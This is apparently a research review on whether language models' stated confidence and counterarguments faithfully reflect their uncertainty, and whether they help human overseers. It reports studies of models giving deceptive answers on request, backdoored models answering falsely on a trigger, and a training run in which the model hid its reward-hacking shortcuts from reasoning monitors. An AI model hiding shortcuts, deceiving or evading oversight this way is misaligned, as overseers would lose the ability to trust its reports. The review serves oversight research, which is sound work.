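A well-calibrated number may not be faithful, as with Reporter B's flat 0.7. A sensible counterargument beside the number doesn't show that it's faithful either. The model could be writing the counterargument only because the prompt asks for one, while something else determines both its answer and its stated confidence.

To test whether the stated number is faithful, researchers need other evidence of the model's uncertainty. They can sample more answers, look inside the network, or see what the model does when it can decline to answer.

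### Comparing doubt in words with varying answers

In MetaFaith, Liu and colleagues used ten sets of questions to score 16 models on how well the decisiveness of their claims matched the agreement among further responses. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The average weights every level of agreement equally, because otherwise a model whose answers rarely vary could score well by always sounding certain.

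Without a request to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often sounded almost completely certain even when their answers varied a lot. Simple requests raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even with the best wording chosen for each set of questions.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence. That is true of a model that always sounds certain, but not of every uninformative model. If agreement is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that makes every claim with the same decisiveness d scores

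$$1-\frac{d^2+(1-d)^2}{2}$$

This is 0.5 when d is 1 and 0.75 when d is 0.5. A model that hedged every claim by the same moderate amount would therefore beat all 16 averages, but its hedging would not help an overseer choose which claims to check.

This makes it harder to judge how much the MetaFaith prompts help. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write standing instructions that described the model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging phrases. Compared with no request, these instructions raised average scores by up to 0.30, with little loss of accuracy. The table shows scores on one set of factual questions with instructions written by GPT-4o.

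| Model | Simple request | Hedging phrases only | Phrases and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

For three of the four models, the hedging phrases alone produced at least two thirds of the improvement. Even the highest score is no better than a model would get by hedging everything equally. The models may well have hedged more where their answers varied more, but these scores can't show it. A correlation between decisiveness and agreement would be more informative. With the simpler prompts, only 2 of the 16 models were significantly more decisive on the question sets where their answers agreed more. Human judges preferred the MetaFaith responses to those from a simple request in 83% of comparisons, but people can prefer hedged responses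 even when the hedging isn't faithful.

Another prompt had the model respond and then revise its response, which is fairly close to asking for counterarguments. Averaged over three sets of factual questions, this prompt raised the score by 0.04 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.07 for GPT-4o mini, lowered it by 0.05 for Qwen2.5 7B, and hardly changed it for two Llama models.

Better calibration doesn't guarantee better faithfulness either. Fact-and-Reflection, the prompt that improved GPT-3's calibration by having it list facts first, cut GPT-4o mini's faithfulness from 0.57 to 0.21 on the same factual questions. But the size of this drop may not mean much. Even the worst possible mismatch would score 0.25 if every level of agreement were equally common, so a score of 0.21 means some levels were probably missing.

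### Signals inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple formula that weights these numbers and adds them up, to predict whether the model's answer is right. If the probe separates right from wrong answers better than the model's stated confidence does, the activations contain information about correctness that the stated confidence leaves out.

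How much information the stated numbers leave out depends on the model. For Gemma 3 4B, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an AUROC of 0.84 for the best probe and 0.55 for stated confidence. But *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found an AUROC of about 0.76 for both in a small forecasting model. The probe's only advantage was better calibration, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. An overseer could probably get much of that benefit by rescaling the stated probabilities using past results. On questions from an unfamiliar news source, though, the AUROC of the stated probabilities fell to 0.59, so rescaling would not be enough there.

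Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of such gaps in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model answered a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it stated. In a Qwen model, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions.

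Each probe's weights define a direction in the model's activation space. Miao and Ungar compared the two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity was below 0.04 in every layer. They concluded that the model holds information about when it is likely to be wrong, but that this information doesn't reach the stated number.

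This evidence is weaker than it looks. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine similarity near 0. Two probes at right angles can also make similar predictions if the activations they rely on tend to rise and fall together. Measuring the correlation between the two probes' predictions would be a more direct test.

Miao and Ungar also took the difference in average activations between high and low confidence and compared it with the difference between high and low accuracy. The similarity between the two reached +0.26 when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, but fell as low as −0.63 when it did both in one response. This suggests asking for confidence separately, and fits Xu and colleagues' finding that models were better calibrated when they hadn't answered first. But Meyer and colleagues found that larger models' confidence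 separated right from wrong answers very well when stated along with the answer. If the confidence and accuracy signals were really opposed, stated confidence should tend to be higher on wrong answers.

Researchers can test cause and effect by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model is running. Miao and Ungar changed Mistral 7B's mean stated confidence on mathematics problems from 23% to 99% this way, so the direction they found does control the stated number. They then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer each answer, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This doesn't show that the model uses the accuracy signal, because a probe trained on the right answers determined the amount of steering.

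Training may strengthen the link between a model's activations and its stated confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training reduced Llama 3 8B's overconfidence from 52 points to about 5. The paper attributes this mainly to a stronger connection between the two in the later layers, rather than a uniform cut in stated confidence. This is compatible with the overconfidence circuit that Zhao and colleagues found in the middle and later layers of other small models.

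### Whether the model acts on its confidence

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether confidence affects what models do. Four models answered 1,000 four-choice factual questions, and the researchers estimated each model's confidence from its token probabilities, rescaled to be well calibrated. In a separate request, each model rated its confidence in its answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The models then got the same questions again, with abstaining as a fifth option.

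GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. It was about 12 percentage points more likely to abstain when its earlier confidence was 0.1 lower. The question's difficulty and subject had much less effect.

The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B towards lower or higher confidence. It abstained 66.5% of the time at the lowest setting and 7.0% at the highest, compared with 28.2% without steering. This is good evidence that an internal signal controls abstaining, but the effect is partly built into the method. They found the steering direction by comparing cases where the model's preference for answering over abstaining was strong with cases where it was weaker. Adding that direction should change how often the model abstains, even if the direction has little to do with confidence in general.

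The results for stated confidence are more relevant to faithfulness. The models' ratings correlated only weakly with the token probabilities, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than those probabilities were. Yet in all four models, the ratings helped predict abstaining even after the researchers controlled for the token probabilities. So the ratings seem to reflect something that affects the models' behaviour, which makes them partly faithful even when they are inaccurate.

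Kumaran and colleagues found little sign that Gemma's activations contain hidden information about whether its answers are right. A probe on activations from just before Gemma answered predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly worse than the 0.62 for token probabilities. Results were better for Gemma 3 4B, but the questions were different and the probe could use activations from after the answer, so the findings don't conflict. Still, the low AUROCs mean that a faithful report of a model's confidence can be a poor guide to whether the model is right.

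None of these experiments included counterarguments. Researchers could extend them by asking the model for its confidence with and without a counterargument, then testing which number better predicts when the model abstains. If counterarguments make stated confidence more faithful, the prediction should improve, even if calibration doesn't.

### Confidence in a deceptive answer

Faithful confidence would be especially useful when a model gives an answer that its own internal signals mark as false. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated confidence reveals such answers. They asked three open models to give two ratings with each answer. "Belief" was how likely the answer was to be factually correct, and "commitment" was how firmly the model could defend it if challenged.

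The researchers used five prompts:

- an ordinary request for an answer;
- a request for a correct answer, delivered persuasively;
- a request for a false answer, stated plainly;
- a request for a false answer that seemed honest;
- the same request for a false answer, with the highest confidence the model could justify.

Another model, GPT-5 Nano, read the reasoning and the answer and flagged responses it judged deceptive. When the prompt asked for a falsehood, average belief in the flagged answers was only about 0.05 to 0.12. Asking for the highest justifiable confidence raised Qwen3 32B's commitment from 0.44 to 0.85 on one set of scenarios, but its belief fell from 0.07 to 0.05.

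Scenarios that put the model under pressure or gave it conflicting incentives led to deceptive answers even when the prompt didn't ask for them. In these cases, low belief separated flagged from unflagged responses with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen on two sets of scenarios, and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Low commitment did worse for Qwen, at 0.73 and 0.72. The paper's highest figure, 0.99, comes from combining responses to all the prompts, so it partly reflects which prompts asked for falsehoods.

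Stated confidence therefore revealed deception in these two models, as long as the question was about truth. A model that has just tested its answer against objections might report how well it can defend the answer instead of how likely the answer is to be true, so an overseer should probably ask explicitly for the probability that the answer is correct.

Low belief may partly indicate that an answer is wrong rather than deceptive. GPT-5 Nano was told not to flag an answer that matched the known right one unless there was a separate attempt to mislead, so nearly all the right answers were in the unflagged group. Comparing deceptive answers with honest mistakes would help separate the two explanations. But the low ratings didn't depend entirely on the original prompt. When the same models rated answers to the ordinary request in a new conversation, average belief was 0.16 to 0.56 for flagged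 answers and 0.77 to 0.81 for the others.

Belief ratings failed with some models that other researchers had given a backdoor by training them to answer falsely whenever an irrelevant trigger appeared. When the trigger was a female name, the average belief rating for false answers was 0.84 for a Gemma model and 0.87 for a Qwen model. None of the confidence measures separated the Qwen model's false answers from its true ones much better than chance. Asad and colleagues suggest that the training had changed which answer these models treated as true. If so, the ratings may have accurately reported what the models held, but they didn't show an overseer that the answers were false.

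### Rewarding doubt that looks good

Models might also stop giving candid ratings if training penalised them for it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar problem with shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well on a task without doing it properly. Google saw the problem in a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

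During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted only those words would have thought shortcuts had fallen by more than half. If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts taken at the start of training.

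In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout training. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

The run didn't involve counterarguments, so any lesson about them is an inference. If developers reward a model for counterarguments that a judge finds thoughtful, the model could get the reward by raising minor doubts that sound careful, such as a remark about an ambiguous word, and leaving out a serious flaw. The overseer would see more doubts and might trust the model more, even though the text had become a worse guide to what was wrong.

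Rewarding only the answer and the stated confidence, as RLCR does, avoids this particular problem but leaves the reasons unchecked.

### Testing whether a counterargument does any work

To test whether a counterargument affects stated confidence, researchers can save a model's answer and counterargument, edit only the counterargument, and have the model state its confidence again. The table shows what to expect if the original counterargument is a sound objection to a wrong answer.

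| Change to the counterargument | If its content matters | If any objection works as a hint | If it has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Confidence rises | Confidence rises | No change |
| Weaken it, for instance by adding a clear mistake | Confidence rises somewhat | No change | No change |
| Swap it for one about another question | Confidence rises about as much as after deletion | No change | No change |
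| Reword it without changing the meaning | No change | No change | No change |

Deleting the counterargument can't show whether it lowered the model's confidence as a good argument or only as a hint, so the test also needs the swap. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.80 with no counterargument and 0.60 with its own. If it also states about 0.60 with an objection to a different question, the content made almost no difference. If it states 0.79, the content probably explains most of the fall. The researchers should repeat the test on right answers with unsound objections, where deleting the objection should change little. They also need many questions, because rewording the request for confidence can move the stated number by several points.

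If confidence doesn't change, the counterargument may still be honest. The model could have accounted for the same doubt before writing it down, so that the text and the number both reflect one internal signal. A probe could help check this. The rewording control is important because edited text might also confuse the model by reading oddly.

Researchers have done parts of this. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with filler. They then checked whether the final answer changed, but not whether the model's stated confidence did. The effect on answers varied greatly between tasks, so models relied heavily on the written reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others.

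Studies already discussed come close in other ways. Damani and colleagues removed a trained model's analysis of its uncertainty and found that calibration got worse, but didn't swap in an analysis of another question. Abbasloo and Cheng used unrelated opposing cases, but measured accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* swapped the confidence targets used in training, not the arguments. A published study that applies the full set of changes to counterarguments and stated confidence is hard to find.

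### Admitting faults in a separate report

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI tried a different way to get honest reports. It trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" on request after its answer, describing how well it followed its instructions and where it fell short. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that took a shortcut therefore loses no reward by admitting it, whereas the training in Google's run seems to have discouraged the model from mentioning one.

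When the model lied or left out its shortcomings in an answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training modestly improved the honesty of confessions. The method relies on the truth being easier to write than a convincing cover story. If the grader can't tell the two apart, training could reward admissions that only look honest, as it could with expressions of doubt.

A model can confess to ignoring an instruction or inventing a source, but if it gives a wrong answer because of a common misconception, it may have nothing to confess. A counterargument could bring up evidence against that answer. Developers could still reward counterarguments separately, as with confessions, by asking for them after the answer and making sure that a serious objection never lowers the answer's score.

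## Do counterarguments help the person who must decide?

Well-calibrated, faithful confidence doesn't help an overseer who ignores or misreads it. An overseer could see a confidence figure, counterarguments from the model that gave the answer, or a second model's case for a different answer. The figure mainly helps the overseer choose which answers to check, while the arguments are supposed to help the overseer check them. Studies that compare all three on the same answers are hard to find, so the evidence comes from separate experiments.

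### How people read a model's confidence

Most users never see a confidence figure and have to judge from the text how sure a model is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 people 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' own confidence, estimated from token probabilities, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the models' usual explanations had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance.

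In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations of different lengths that began with phrases like "I am not sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' actual confidence. People trusted explanations less when they began with an expression of doubt, but trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Counterarguments make a response longer, so they could conceivably raise trust in the answer they are meant to challenge.

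The models also gave made-up reasons for doubt when told to sound unsure. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity, but then added that the carts might be moving in different directions.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Here, people's calibration and discrimination improved, but their decisions did not. On the multiple-choice questions, where people also gave their own answers, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They were better at telling which answers to doubt but didn't have better answers to give instead. An overseer who can look things up or ask an expert should benefit more from knowing which answers to doubt.

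### Reasons from the model that gave the answer

Hills proposed asking models "could you be wrong?" as a way to improve human decisions, but did not measure any decisions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small study in which sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT's help, then tried again with suggested follow-up prompts, one of which asked why ChatGPT's answer might be wrong. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases and switched from wrong to right in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Because they could choose other prompts, such as asking for sources, these results are weak evidence about the effect of counterarguments alone.

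In the paper's main experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions after reading prepared responses, half of which were wrong. Adding an explanation raised people's accuracy from 67% to 78% when the model was right, but lowered it from 22% to 17% when the model was wrong. Adding links to sources raised accuracy in both cases, to 73% and 32%, even though 189 people never clicked on one.

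Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People were right 30% of the time when they read a contradictory explanation and 17% when they read a consistent one. The contradictions worked rather like accidental counterarguments, and they were informative because none of the explanations for right answers had any. However, the contradictory and consistent explanations were for different questions, which could account for some of the gap.

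In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can help people check its own work. They had 106 freelancers judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written about its own answer. For every wrong answer, experts thought at least one point was likely to send the research in a useful direction.

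The list didn't help. People who had it got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those without it. Someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong.

Some systems offer counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a recommendation. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, tested these in a simulated hiring task. The analysis included 294 people, who chose between pairs of candidates first alone, then with an AI assistant's recommendations, and then alone again. When a pair included a man and a woman, the assistant always favoured the same gender. Some people also saw an explanation, for example that the other candidate would have been recommended with a better education score.

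The explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the recommendations, but they did affect later choices. People who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender the assistant had favoured, while those who had seen them shifted away from it. Only eight people had noticed a bias. The shift away isn't clearly an improvement, since it may just replace one bias with another. The analysis of later choices also covered only 130 people. The explanations left out the real reason for the recommendations, gender, which a good counterargument would have included.

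### Arguments for both answers

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had 80 people judge whether claims were true. Some saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, and others saw its arguments for and against the claim without a verdict. The table shows how often people were right when ChatGPT's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
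|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |

Compared with a one-sided explanation, arguments for both answers raised accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 when ChatGPT was right. If a share p of a model's answers is right, showing both sides improves decisions overall only when

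$$21(1-p)>14p$$

which means that p must be below 0.6. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so people did better overall with the one-sided explanation. Some of the loss may have come from hiding the verdict, which an overseer would normally see. Reading Wikipedia worked about as well as reading both sides, but it took two and a half times as long as reading a one-sided explanation.

People who saw both sides mostly went by which argument seemed stronger. In about a quarter of their comments, though, they said both arguments supported the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the side it was given, which was a useful clue. A more capable model would probably remove that clue by arguing both sides well.

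In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues let 192 people question GPT-3.5 before answering. Half of them first read its arguments for both answers. This group got 73% of questions right, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. An exploratory analysis found that the arguments helped when the model was wrong and did no clear harm when it was right. However, people who read them had a worse Brier score (0.376 against 0.329), probably because they were less sure of the model's answers, three quarters of which were right.

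A confidence figure could help decide when to show both sides. Si and colleagues similarly suggest showing the model's explanation when it is likely to be right and the source passages when it isn't. If people judged Reporter C's 100 answers as accurately as they did in the table, they would make about 71 right decisions with one-sided explanations for every answer and 68 with both sides for every answer. Showing both sides for only the 40 low-confidence answers, and one-sided explanations for the rest, would give about 74. This wouldn't work with Reporter B, because its confidence is the same for every answer.

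### Debate compared with a single adviser

In an AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Researchers usually compare this with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. According to later reviews, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges who could not see a text the debaters had read. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges on many tasks and found that, when the debaters had no extra information, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. When one debater could choose its side, debate helped if that debater chose the wrong answer and hurt if it chose the right one.

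Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half of the participants were sceptical of mainstream views on the disease. GPT-4o acted either as the debaters or as a single adviser. Participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after debates and fell from 61% to 60% after hearing the adviser. Their confidence was also more accurate after debates, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 (lower is better).

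But the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. The paper's detailed results imply that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. If people responded in the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time, it would have done better than debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a user normally reviews one model's answer, and most current models are right more than half the time on ordinary questions. For such models, debate may be worth using mainly on the answers most likely to be wrong.

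The latest experiment with people also favours debate, but less clearly than its title suggests. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. Among people who read a debate, accuracy rose significantly, from 41% to 58%, while among those with a single adviser it went from 51% to 49%. However, people who start at 41% on two-choice questions could move towards 50% just by guessing again. The percentages also imply groups of only 92 and 80 people, so the final 9-point gap between the groups could easily be chance.

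People's confidence after a debate somewhat predicted whether they were right. Across this group and others who later discussed the debate, 61% of judgements were right. Of the judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but these were only 28% of all judgements.

Carro and colleagues found mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers a possible explanation for such differences. In its experiments, one model chose an answer and a critic could agree or disagree. For three of five pairs of models, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than with a single adviser, and rejected right answers about as often. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate.

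In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and judges checked much less themselves once there was a critic. If people react the same way, a weak critic could give an overseer a false sense that someone has already checked the answer.

### Assigned and real disagreement

Groups have long used a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared this with real disagreement. People came up with more and better solutions to a problem when someone truly disagreed with them than when someone played the part. The study didn't measure whether people's confidence was accurate, so it bears on overseers only indirectly.

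A model that must argue against its own answer is like an assigned devil's advocate. How much this matters depends on why assigned dissent works less well than sincere dissent. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people find it hard to argue for things they don't believe, so their objections can be superficial. A fluent model might have less trouble. But fluency won't help if listeners discount an objection because they know someone had to make it.

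AI devil's advocates have had modest effects in groups. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member with a minority opinion felt less alone when an AI argued against the majority. Junior members saw little effect on the decisions, though, and one doubted that it was worth the effort.

A second model that answers the question independently is closer to a real dissenter. If the overseer saw its objection only when it disagreed, an objection would carry some information. But two models can share a misconception, and then the overseer would see no objection to a wrong answer.

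### When a model can make either side convincing

The main objection to all these methods is that a persuasive model can make a strong case for a wrong answer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. AI changed people's attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than the canvassers did and was also better at getting them to donate. In the paper's earlier experiments, AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters.

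Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that being good at changing minds is related to being good at defending falsehoods, though the two aren't the same. When a single adviser disagreed with someone's first answer, it changed their mind 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong, so being right helped, but not by a large margin. Of the 133 times an adviser changed someone's mind, the new answer was right only 62 times. Overseers should therefore be careful about acting on a counterargument they find convincing without checking anything.

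Supporters of debate reply that this is a reason to have two advisers. The skill of two equally persuasive advisers should partly cancel out, and the honest one has the advantage if lies are harder to defend than to expose. Khan and colleagues' results support this, since judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive but less accurate when single advisers were stronger. Judges learn little from the debaters' confidence, because both sides usually expect to win.

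Honesty may not keep its advantage as models improve. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and others in which training through debate improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker AI judge. In experiments by Carro's team, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate they had read. A copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a copy that alone held a wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. With panels of different models, the pattern reversed. The judges were AIs with beliefs supplied by the researchers, so people may behave differently.

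The reply also gives less support to counterarguments from the model that gave the answer. In a debate, each side has a reason to find the other's worst mistake. When one model writes both the answer and the objection, no opponent can expose a weak objection, so the model could get away with raising only minor doubts. A separate critic rewarded for finding real errors would reduce this risk, as long as the overseer can check the errors it reports.
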